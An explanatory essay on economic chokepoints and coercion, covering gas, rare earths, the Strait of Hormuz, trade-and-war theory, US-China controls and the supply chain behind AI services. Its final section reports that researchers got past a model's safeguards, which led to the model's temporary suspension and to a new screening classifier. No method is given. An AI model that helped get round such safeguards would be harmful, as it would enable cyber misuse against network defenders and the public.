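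If both sides knew all the numbers, they would have little reason to go through with the cut-off. Wagner notes that bargaining theory attributes most haggling to what the parties do not know about each other. He also notes that the party that needs a deal less may be the more impatient one. A is in this position in the first month, so an opponent who understood this might choose a short, sudden cut-off over a long one.

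### Russian gas and Germany, 2022

Completed cut-offs are a biased sample of threats. Clayton and colleagues point out that governments do not have to carry out their most powerful threats, because the targets comply. To find such threats, the researchers used large language models to search companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports. Western firms mostly reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, while Chinese firms responded to export controls by doing more research at home. Completed cut-offs can still be used to compare the losses people feared with those that followed.

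When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was importing about 55 per cent of its gas from Russia. The head of the chemicals company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted that losing the gas would reduce German output by 6 to 12 per cent, while economists including Benjamin Moll and Moritz Schularick predicted a loss of 1 to 3 per cent in the first year. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models.

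Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, compare these forecasts with what happened. In June 2022 Russia cut the flow through Nord Stream 1, the direct pipeline to Germany, to 40 per cent. It later cut the flow to about 20 per cent and stopped it on 31 August. Explosions destroyed the pipeline four weeks later. The German economy still grew by almost 2 per cent in 2022, although it shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter and then stagnated.

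The forecasts compared a year with a cut-off to the same year without one, so actual growth does not test them directly. But if the cut-off had cost 12 per cent of output, the economy would have grown by about 12 per cent without it, which is absurd for Germany. Moll and Schularick had an interest in the answer because they were judging their own forecast, but the economist Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that events had confirmed it.

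Germany adjusted mainly by replacing much of the Russian gas with imports from other countries, including American liquefied gas that arrived through Dutch terminals, and by using less. Between July 2022 and March 2023 it used about 20 per cent less gas than in previous years, with industry reducing its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Output in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals and glass fell by up to 20 per cent, but manufacturers further down the supply chain could import what they needed. Total industrial production declined only slightly.

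The pessimists had expected shortages to spread from one industry to the next because each needed gas or something made with it. Moll and colleagues use a simple calculation to explain why a little flexibility prevents this. If production requires gas in a fixed proportion, losing 20 per cent of the gas means losing 20 per cent of output. If the elasticity of substitution between gas and other inputs is just 0.05, output falls by only 2.7 per cent. Gas is a small part of total costs, so even a slight ability to use something else goes a long way. (This elasticity is much lower than those in Clayton and colleagues' formula because it measures how easily firms can do without gas, and not how easily they can buy it from another seller.)

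Germany also had time to prepare. It kept buying Russian gas and filling its storage between April and August. Critics argued that a cut-off in March would have been disastrous, but Moll and colleagues calculate that without those deliveries, storage would still have been about 25 per cent full at the end of the following winter, instead of about 65 per cent. Their calculation assumes the same reductions in use, and it starts in spring, when the heating season was ending. The Russian company Gazprom had kept Germany's largest storage site almost empty in 2021, and a complete cut-off early that winter would have been much harder to withstand.

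High prices did much to reduce gas use. Hassan points out that the optimistic forecast assumed governments would let high prices encourage people to save gas, and that governments have often done otherwise. In 1988, Wagner made a related point about oil. If an importing country rations a scarce good without using prices, its foreign supplier may have more bargaining power than the market alone would give it. High prices also hurt German workers, whose real wages fell more in 2022 than in any year since records began in 1950, a loss that is largely not visible in the growth figures.

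Russia probably gained more from threatening to cut off Germany's gas than from doing it. While Germany feared losing the gas, its government refused to ban Russian imports and, many observers thought, was more cautious about supporting Ukraine. Moll and colleagues think German leaders overestimated their dependence. Once the gas had stopped and the economy had survived, Russia lost much of its leverage because Germany no longer feared a cut-off. A threat can therefore succeed because the target overestimates its own vulnerability, as long as nobody tests it.

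### Rare earths and Japan, 2010

On 7 September 2010, a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands in the East China Sea that both countries claim. Japan detained the captain. Later that month, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. At the time, China produced more than 90 per cent of the world's supply. Japan released the captain on 24 September, and shipments had resumed by late November. The Chinese government denied ordering an embargo, and researchers still disagree about whether one took place.

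Shortages cannot explain the captain's release, because the reported stoppage had lasted only a few days and Japanese manufacturers had stocks to use. China was also putting pressure on Japan in other ways, having suspended high-level contacts and detained four employees of a Japanese construction company. If rare earths influenced the decision, it was because Japan feared future losses. Because neither side had yet lost much, the case only weakly supports the idea that the side losing faster gives in first.

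Japan's later response is easier to interpret. China had reduced its rare-earth export quotas for all buyers that year, and prices rose severalfold before falling again. Japanese manufacturers found ways to use less of the metals. The Japanese government and a trading company helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company that built a processing plant in Malaysia. Over the next decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, but Japan still bought almost all of its heavy rare earths, which are scarcer, from China.

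The rest of the world made less progress. Akimitsu measures concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each country's percentage share, so a complete monopoly scores 10,000. Rare-earth processing scores 8,100, which a single country with 90 per cent of the market would produce on its own. For every mineral with reported reserves, Akimitsu finds deposits less concentrated than refining. Other countries could build refineries, but that takes years and the incentive fades when prices fall. Molycorp, which had reopened an American rare-earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. In 2025 China could still use rare earths as leverage in its trade dispute with the United States.

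### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Iran's disruption of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz shows how quickly a weaker state can impose losses on stronger ones. In the first half of 2025, almost 21 million barrels of oil and oil products passed through the strait each day (Ferragamo, *The Strait of Hormuz*, 2026), about a fifth of world consumption. War between Iran and the United States and Israel began early in 2026, and prices rose worldwide. Six months later tanker traffic was down 90 per cent, according to Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint*.

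The world oil market usually protects importers from the loss of one seller, but this time it spread the damage. When so much oil is suddenly missing, buyers everywhere compete for what is left, and prices rise even in countries that import nothing from the Gulf.

Experts cited in ynet's *Iran's Hormuz gamble* (2026) said that Iran saw its ability to disrupt the Strait of Hormuz as critical leverage over the United States, even if keeping up the pressure risked renewed fighting. The two countries agreed to a sixty-day ceasefire in mid-June, but it had collapsed by mid-July. Oil prices may have encouraged the United States to accept the ceasefire, but the two sides were also bombing each other, so it is impossible to tell from this case how much prices contributed.

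Iran could also use the strait selectively. Brookings' *Chokepoints and coercion* (2026) warns that passage through such waterways may come to depend on political relationships. Russia tried a similar approach with gas, stopping deliveries to some European countries while offering Germany a new pipeline. Selective pressure gives each target a reason to make its own deal, which makes it harder for the targets to hold out together.

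Iran was losing too. Khatinoglu and Soghom's *Iran's attempt to weaponise the Strait of Hormuz has economically backfired* (2026) argued in July that Iran had done the most damage to itself and to the Asian markets its remaining oil exports relied on. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's economic weapon is failing as oil bypasses Hormuz*, an opinion article, claimed that Iran had already used its strongest leverage and failed. Both outlets had little sympathy for Iran, but later news reports support the point that oil was finding other routes. On 2 December, Associated Press' *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026) described substantial flows through pipelines around the strait and in tankers escorted by American forces, which had softened the shock to the world economy.

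The sequence resembles the first part of the invented example, with oil importers in A's position. Their losses began early, and Iran's best chance of winning concessions was before they found ways around the strait. But part of the solution was military, and naval escorts can't get payments through SWIFT.

Giving in might not have brought importers quick relief either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* explained in July that sea mines, transit fees and billions of dollars' worth of damaged infrastructure would slow the return of normal traffic even if the ceasefire lasted. A threat to continue a cut-off is weaker when much of the harm would continue anyway, because the target gains less by conceding.

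Iran still had some leverage in December. Five tankers had struck mines in two days, and a barrel of Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost $96.30, according to Ship & Bunker's *Oil Gains As Iran Sabre-Rattling Intensifies But Hormuz Flows Remain Intact* (2026). But Gulf shipping had largely recovered, and analysts at the bank ING expected a growing oil surplus in 2027. The founder of one energy consultancy predicted that the state oil companies of Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi would store more oil near their main customers. Those customers would then have more time before another closure hurt them.

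## Does mutual dependence prevent conflict between states?

Liberals and realists in international relations have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that countries that trade heavily with each other have too much to lose to start a fight. Realists reply that depending on a rival gives a government something new to fear. Both sides cite statistics and have an explanation for the First World War. Iran's disruption of the Strait of Hormuz is a different case, because a war had already begun and Iran had almost no trade with the United States or Israel to lose.

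### Three views of trade and war

The British journalist Norman Angell made the liberal case famous in *The Great Illusion* (1910), which argued that conquest no longer paid. A medieval army could carry off gold and cattle, but by 1910 much of a rich country's wealth consisted of credit, contracts and working businesses, which an invader would destroy by seizing them. If German soldiers emptied the vaults of the Bank of England, British banks would fail, and so would the German banks and merchants that did business with them. Angell called war futile, though many later readers thought he had declared it impossible. He expected governments to keep preparing for it as long as they believed it paid. Later liberals added that exporters and investors with money abroad will press their governments for restraint.

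Realists such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer start from the premise that no authority can make states keep their agreements. A country that imports its oil or food benefits in normal times but may lose the supply in a crisis, when the need is greatest. Its government therefore has a reason to seize the source or build a navy to guard the route, and that navy gives other governments a reason to worry. On this view, trade creates new things to fight over, and a prudent state limits its dependence on possible enemies.

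The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that dependence can encourage either peace or war, depending on what leaders expect of future trade. Suppose trade with a rival is worth 10 a year to a country while it lasts, and losing it would cost 20. If the country's leaders see a 90 per cent chance that trade will continue, its expected value is 7 (nine-tenths of 10, minus a tenth of 20). If they see a 50 per cent chance, the expected value is minus 5, even though the goods are still arriving. A dependent state that expects trade to continue has a strong reason to keep the peace, but an equally dependent state that expects to lose it may decide to fight before its position gets worse. The clearest example is Japan in 1941, which bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. The American embargo convinced Japan's leaders that the supply would not return on terms they could accept.

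In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland examined forty periods of great-power rivalry between 1790 and 1991, and judged that trade and investment played a significant part in about three-quarters of them. But historians can find pessimism about trade in the papers of almost any government that went to war, and that pessimism may result from hostility with other causes. Copeland's theory is most convincing when expectations about trade changed first and for an identifiable reason, as Japan's did.

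### What the statistical studies found

Political scientists usually test these views with yearly data on pairs of countries. They record how much the two countries traded and whether they had a militarized dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. Most of these disputes end well short of war.

John Oneal and Bruce Russett ran the best-known tests. Their 1997 study, *The Classical Liberals Were Right*, used about 21,000 yearly observations, from 1950 to 1985, of pairs of countries that were neighbours or included a major power. They divided the trade between two countries by each country's national income and used the lower result, reasoning that the less dependent country is freer to start a dispute. Pairs that traded more relative to income had fewer disputes, even after Oneal and Russett allowed for democracy, alliances, economic growth and relative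 strength. They later extended the data back to the 1880s. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in trade dependence lowered a pair's yearly risk of a dispute by more than 40 per cent, which would reduce a 5 per cent risk to under 3 per cent. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have since applied this kind of finding to people and AI systems.

Katherine Barbieri reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 1996. She studied about 14,000 pair-years between 1870 and 1938 and found that extensive trade ties made militarized disputes more likely, whether or not the two countries depended on each other equally. Trade had no clear effect on full-scale wars, which are too rare for precise estimates.

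Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured dependence. Barbieri divided the trade between two countries by each country's total trade, where Oneal and Russett had used national income. The two measures are related:

share of total trade = (trade with partner / national income) ÷ (total trade / national income)

Barbieri measures a country's dependence on a partner as that partner's share of its total trade, while Oneal and Russett measure trade with the partner as a share of national income. The two measures can rank countries in opposite orders. Suppose one country has a national income of 100 and total trade of 2, half of it with its neighbour, and another has the same income and total trade of 100, with 10 of it with its neighbour. The first country is more dependent on its neighbour by Barbieri's measure (50 per cent against 10) but less dependent by Oneal and Russett's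 (1 per cent against 10). Erik Gartzke and Quan Li pointed out in 2003 that a high share of total trade can simply mean that a country trades little with the world. Losing 1 per cent of national income would deter few governments, so Oneal and Russett's measure is the better test of whether potential losses restrain a state. Barbieri's may capture how few other partners a country has, which is also of interest to realists.

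Even with a better measure, researchers disagreed about whether trade reduces conflict. Nathaniel Beck, Jonathan Katz and Richard Tucker reanalysed the 1997 data in 1998. They noted that two countries that fought last year are more likely to fight this year, so each year is not independent evidence. When they accounted for this, the effect of trade shrank sharply and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. Oneal and Russett ran new tests in reply and still found the effect.

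Causation may also run the other way, since companies avoid trading with countries that might soon be at war with their own. In 2004 Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated both effects together and found that conflict reduced trade but trade did not reduce conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett repeated the analysis in 2010, accounting more fully for the size of countries and the distance between them, and found that each reduced the other.

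Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found in 2008, using data from 1950 to 2000, that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while openness to trade with other countries made it more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. If that is right, a government that diversifies its suppliers for safety also has one less reason for restraint.

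Together, these studies moderately support the claim that trade reduces the risk of disputes, at least since 1945. They provide much less evidence about war between great powers, because there have been very few such wars and since 1945 the great powers have also had nuclear weapons to deter them.

### Why costly wars happen at all

All three views treat lost trade as one factor that states weigh when deciding whether to fight. But every war brings losses, with or without trade, and states still fight. Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that most theories fail to explain why. If both sides expect losses from a war, they should be able to find a settlement that gives each what it would expect to get from fighting, while avoiding those losses.

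Suppose that states A and B dispute a province worth 100. A would win a war with a probability of 60 per cent, and each side would lose 10 from the fighting, whoever won. A can therefore expect 50 from war (60 minus 10), and B can expect 30 (40 minus 10). Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range, 20, equals their combined losses from the fighting. If war would also destroy trade worth 5 to each side, the range widens to between 45 and 75.

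Fearon found two convincing explanations for why rational leaders acting in their country's interest might fail to reach a deal even though one exists. He thought a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, was weaker because states can usually add side payments or link the dispute to another issue. He set aside cases in which leaders gain from a war while their citizens suffer for it, although he considered such cases very important in practice.

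One explanation is that a state has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose A has secretly improved its army and would win with a probability of 85 per cent. It now expects 75 from war, but B still believes the old figure and will concede no more than 70. Announcing its strength would not convince B, because a weaker A would make the same announcement. A may not want to demonstrate the improvement either, since B could then prepare for it. If war would also end trade worth 5 to each side, A would settle for 70 and B would concede up to 75, which makes a settlement possible. But B's greater fear of war also gives A a reason to demand more, so the net effect of trade on the risk of war is uncertain.

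Gartzke, Li and Charles Boehmer built a different argument for economic ties on this point in *Investing in the Peace* (2001). A leader who threatens a neighbour may frighten foreign investors, and keeping up the threat while they sell shows that the issue matters, because a bluffer would be less willing to accept the losses. Trade and finance therefore let governments demonstrate resolve without moving troops, while a country with few economic ties has no such signal to send. Using data on disputes from 1951 to 1985, they found that financial ties contributed to peace independently of trade and democracy. The argument implies that economic pressure short of war can help keep the peace, because each sanction or market panic gives the two sides information they might otherwise have obtained by fighting.

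Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them would later have a reason to break it. Suppose the province yields 10 a year for ten years, war costs each side 10, and A's chance of winning will rise from 60 to 90 per cent after the first year. If they fight now, A expects 50 and B expects 30, so both would do better if A gave B 40 over the ten years. But nobody can make A keep that promise after the first year. B would then have only a 10 per cent chance of winning the remaining 90, which is less than enough to cover the cost of war, so A would have no reason to give it anything more. B can therefore get at most 10 by waiting, and does better to fight at once.

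Trade would make peace the better choice for B only if it were worth more than 20 to B, twice the direct cost of fighting. B would also have to believe that a much stronger A would keep trading on the same terms. Copeland's pessimistic states are in this position, and they lack assurance that the trade itself will continue.

Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of commitment problem. One kind arises when states bargain over something that will affect their future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A small concession can then lead to larger demands later.

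### The hard case of 1914

Europe's great powers were close trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and Germany was Russia's largest trading partner. Angell's defenders point out that the war ruined winners and losers alike, as he had predicted. This supports his claim that war is ruinous even for the winners, but not the stronger claim that the prospect of ruin keeps governments from fighting.

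Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu offered a better liberal defence in *Trading on Preconceptions* (2012). They argued that the 1914 crisis began in the less integrated east of Europe, between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which Russia backed. More integrated powers had settled earlier crises, including two over Morocco, without fighting, but in 1914 their alliances drew them into a quarrel that had started elsewhere. This explains where the war began better than it explains Germany's part in it. Germany was deeply integrated into the world economy, yet its leaders encouraged Austria-Hungary to act against Serbia and then declared war on Russia and France. Their invasion of Belgium brought Britain, Germany's largest export market, into the war.

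Realists see the outbreak of war in 1914 as confirmation that trade cannot outweigh fears about security. Germany relied on imported food and raw materials that the British navy could stop. It justified building a large fleet partly as a way to protect its trade, and the fleet helped to turn Britain against it. Copeland adds that German leaders expected the British, French and Russian empires to close more of the world to German business. Most historians give more weight to the army's fear of Russia, whose rearmament programme was due to finish around 1917. That fear closely fits Fearon's commitment problem, because Russia could not credibly promise not to use its future strength. Some German generals preferred to fight while they thought they could win, and no plausible amount of trade would have reassured them.

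### The United States and China, 2025–26

The rivalry between the United States and China is the most important current test of whether mutual dependence restrains states. American rules limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. China's leverage comes from its hold on rare earths and several other minerals. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) puts China's share of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, at 99 per cent.

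In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for wider American chip controls. The next spring President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods and China retaliated. Within days the new American tariffs had reached 145 per cent and the Chinese ones 125 per cent. In April China also imposed export controls on certain rare earths. The two governments cut the tariffs in May and announced a framework deal in June. That month Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that China had "cornered the market" in rare earths and put the United States in a "crunch" (quoted in Farrell, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*). Farrell and Newman (2025), in *The Weaponized World Economy*, treated the June deal as a turning point because it showed that the United States was no longer the only power with chokepoints.

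A second round followed in October 2025, when China greatly widened its rare-earth controls and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. The two presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. TVB News' *White House releases fact sheet with new details on U.S.-China trade deal* (2025) reported that China paused the October controls and the United States dropped the extra tariff. Fortune (2025) reported that China would also issue general export licences for rare earths, gallium and other minerals, and end its investigations of American chip companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* noted that the two governments released no joint text, so each had only its own account of what the other had promised.

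Setser, in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, contrasts China with the European Union, which accepted high American tariffs in exchange for access to the American market. China refused similar terms. Its mineral controls threatened to shut down the American car industry and complicate military production, and the Trump administration rolled back tariffs and narrowed some planned export restrictions. The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differ in other ways. European officials say they gave in because they depend on the United States for defence. China had also closed its market to American goods, hoping farm states would pressure Washington.

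The truce has held for thirteen months without settling much. In November 2026 American officials were still complaining that companies could not get enough rare earths, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reported that shipments remained far below their level before the 2025 escalation. In the same article, a former Chinese diplomat said that China now keeps its promises "step by step", which leaves it something to withhold. Seth's *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* (2026) reported that in June China had put ten American firms on its export control list and restricted 46 from government procurement. American courts had struck down some of Trump's tariffs, and his administration planned to replace them under another law.

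On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. American officials were trying to close both routes. China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures. China's suspended export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to return on 28 November, so it could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reported that China instead extended the suspension to 27 January. The main truce expires earlier, on 10 January.

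### Is this deterrence?

In some respects the truce looks like deterrence. Each government has shown that it can do serious damage but has held back from doing all it could. Zhao Minghao, a scholar at Fudan University, told The Straits Times that China "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American chip controls go further.

Mutual chokepoints did not prevent the escalation of 2025. The United States and China both used theirs before negotiating, and they agreed to a truce after seeing the damage. This fits the argument by Gartzke and colleagues that economic pressure conveys information. By June 2025, officials in Washington could no longer doubt, as they could before April, that China would restrict rare earths on such a scale or that American industry would suffer so soon.

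Chinese leverage also failed to stop the chip rule of November 2026, though it may have softened or delayed it. China's restraint afterwards has explanations besides mutual dependence. Xi faces a major party congress in 2027 and wants stable relations before it. Trump had just helped to reinstate Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia and a supporter of sales to China. Chinese officials were also waiting to see how strictly the United States would enforce the rule. The standoff is good evidence that a chokepoint can make a stronger economy retreat from a trade war, but it is weak evidence about armed conflict because neither government was close to using force over tariffs or chips.

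The truce has also done little to solve the commitment problem. An opinion column, *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026), argues that neither government has built mutual assurances and both are preparing for the next round. Advanced chips make such assurances harder because they resemble the objects that, in Powell's argument, affect future strength. If American officials believe that AI will decide military and economic power, trading chips for Chinese minerals today could weaken their position in every later negotiation.

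### The chokepoint security dilemma

*The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell 2026) summarizes an article that Farrell, Newman and the political scientist Yeling Tan published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026 on what happens when many governments prepare for such contests at once. A decade ago, most governments saw global supply chains as a source of efficiency. Now they see a contest in which each great power should control as many chokepoints as possible and deny them to its rivals. Farrell and his co-authors accept that this view can look sensible to each government on its own, but they object that policymakers count their own leverage and overlook how others will react to it.

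The result is a security dilemma, in which one side's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened and respond in kind. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the military version in the 1970s. In the economic version, a country restricts a technology to stay ahead of its rival, and the rival tightens its hold on a mineral so it can retaliate. Both countries then have more ways to hurt each other, and companies in third countries lose business to both.

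The Dutch company ASML is already in that position. It is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and American pressure has kept it from selling them to China. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would extend the ban to less advanced machines made by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. China might respond by withholding rare earths.

Fearon's work suggests a gap in this argument. He wrote that a security dilemma can explain why states arm, but does not by itself explain why they fail to strike a bargain that avoids the fight. For chokepoints, the missing explanation is probably that they lose value over time. The United States is financing new sources of rare earths, and China is trying to make its own advanced chips. A government that expects its chokepoint to be worthless in five years has a reason to use it now, and a government that expects a cut-off has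 a reason to strike before its opponent has built up stockpiles. These are commitment problems of the kind Powell described, and more of them arise as each side acquires more chokepoints.

Governments still have a strong case for acquiring chokepoints. A state that acquires none while others do may end up like Hirschman's small country, unable to answer a threat. China had something to withhold in 2025 and avoided the terms that the European Union accepted. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, describes a world where economic warfare is replacing globalization's promise of mutual gain. According to Small Wars Journal's *Economic War Comes of Age* (2026), he advises that success depends on using chokepoints with discipline, protecting selected weak points and coordinating with allies. Like Drezner, he fears that overuse could erode American power.

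Jervis thought a security dilemma was milder when states could protect themselves without threatening others. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* recommends measures closer to this, such as diversifying away from critical dependencies. An American stockpile of rare-earth magnets would keep factories running without closing any in China, so it should alarm Chinese leaders less than an export ban on chipmaking machines. But the stockpile would also make it safer for the United States to tighten its chip controls again, so Chinese leaders would still have good reason to be wary of it.

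## Who holds the chokepoints: governments, companies or AI systems?

The Chinese government can't take back a magnet that is already in an American warehouse. An AI system in a control room may be easier to cut off, because it often runs on another company's computers and that company can stop it at any time. The company also depends on a chain of suppliers, including the maker of the machines that print the chips. Several companies and governments could therefore cut off the same service, some within hours and others only over years.

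### The layers beneath an AI service

The table starts with the deepest layer. The last column roughly estimates how long a large customer with no alternative ready would need to replace what it lost.

| Layer | Who can deny access | Who can watch its use | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | ASML, the Dutch and American governments | ASML, when it services the machines | A decade or more |
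| Advanced chips | Chip designers, chip factories and their governments | Hardly anyone after the sale | Three to five years for a new factory |
| Data centres and electricity | Building owners, grid companies, the host government | The building's owner, in part | Two to ten years |
| Cloud services | The cloud company and its government | The cloud company and, with a legal order, its government | Months to years |
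| Models | The developer and its government | The developer | Minutes to months |
| Plant software | The vendor, if it hosts or licenses the software | The vendor, if it has remote access | One to several years |

If ASML stopped selling its most advanced machines to a chipmaker, the chipmaker would hardly notice at first, because the machines it already owned would keep working. The harm would come over years, as rivals bought better machines and the chipmaker ran short of parts for its own. The American government shares control of this chokepoint. Dubach points out in *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline* that ASML's machines contain American technology, so Washington could restrict their sale with the kind of rule it used against Huawei. ASML may also have a quicker method, since Bloomberg reported in 2024 that it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. China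 is trying to build a replacement, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that had yet to produce a working chip.

One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the great majority of the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the ones that run AI. TSMC's first advanced factory in Arizona took about four years from the start of construction to reach volume production. But chips already in a data centre keep working without anyone's permission, so chip controls mainly limit how fast a country can expand. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that even this power will last, because developers learn to do more with fewer chips, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the system that polices it.

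The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity*, a study of AI export controls (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Dubach puts the shares of large clusters of AI chips at 74.5 per cent for the United States, 14.1 per cent for China and 4.8 per cent for the European Union. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

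A local grid company may hold the electricity chokepoint. Data centres used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026), but they cluster where the grid has little spare capacity. Their share of Irish electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and Ireland now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their maximum demand. In West London, where data centres had taken up much of the local capacity, some housing developers learned they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection. A company that lost a data centre there could not quickly build another nearby.

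According to Dubach, three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, supply about 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market. They can suspend a customer's account, and the 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities compel them to hand over data they store abroad. Marciniak adds that one company may be an AI developer's cloud provider, investor and competitor, which makes its interests hard to determine.

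Woodward and Rogoyski report that the fifty top-ranked general-purpose AI models all come from the United States or China. Most customers use the strongest models over the internet, so each question and answer passes through the systems of the developer or of a cloud company that hosts the model. Someone who uses a model to draft letters may be able to switch to a rival in minutes, but a grid operator would want to test the replacement for months.

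A few large firms, such as Siemens, ABB and Honeywell, supply much of the software that runs plants, and it usually runs on the plant's own computers. The vendor can withhold updates and engineers, but it often has no way to stop the plant. Operators keep these systems for fifteen years or more and replace them during planned shutdowns. If the vendor adds an AI system that runs in its own data centre, as OATI does in California, it gains the ability to turn that system off remotely.

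Keohane and Nye distinguish sensitivity, which is how quickly a disruption does harm, from vulnerability, which is how hard the harm is to remedy. Users of AI are vulnerable at the deep layers, such as chips, because losing access to new ones does little harm in the first month but is very hard to remedy. They are sensitive at the model layer, where a loss hurts at once but can often be remedied. Plant software can make users both sensitive and vulnerable, because a refinery stops without its control system and cannot install another in a week.

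### Nayara Energy, 2025

Nayara Energy runs one of India's largest refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to the company, and Nayara's staff lost access to email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services after about a week. By then Nayara had found an Indian company, Rediff, to host its email.

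The EU had authority over Microsoft's business in Europe but not over Nayara's refinery in India. Microsoft probably had far more to lose in Europe than at Nayara, which would make its decision similar to SWIFT's in 2018.

The refinery kept running because the lost services did not control it. Nayara did cut its output that summer, but mainly because shipowners and buyers were avoiding its fuel. A week is quick for a legal dispute, but it would have been a long wait if Microsoft had hosted an AI system operating the refinery.

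### The June 2026 withdrawal

The American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defence against hackers.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone within hours. Its older models stayed available.

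*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' different accounts of the reason. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and their report reached the government. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made Fable usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the method had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. Tech Policy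 Press, citing a single source, mentions another possible motive, which is that officials feared a group with links to China had gained access to Mythos.

In Farrell and Newman's terms, the United States clearly had authority over the hub, since Anthropic is an American company, but US institutions were less well prepared. The Commerce Department probably relied on an "is informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on a company at once, without the usual public consultation. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but their legal reach in this case was doubtful. Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and that the controls had not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to such remote access.

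The government loosened the order on 26 June, when it let some American organisations use Mythos again, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of computing power. Some of these promises continued existing work.

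The withdrawal hit some users hard and most only lightly. At businesses that had built the models into their operations, work stopped mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and customers who reached the models through large cloud platforms lost them at the same moment. Most had no claim under their contracts, because the provider was obeying the law. But the models were only three days old, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that other models could do most of the same tasks about as well, except in some kinds of cyber defence. CEPA, a Washington think tank, likewise thought the order had hurt the people who defend networks. The cut-off would have done far more damage after a year, once companies had redesigned their work around the models and let go of the people who used to do it.

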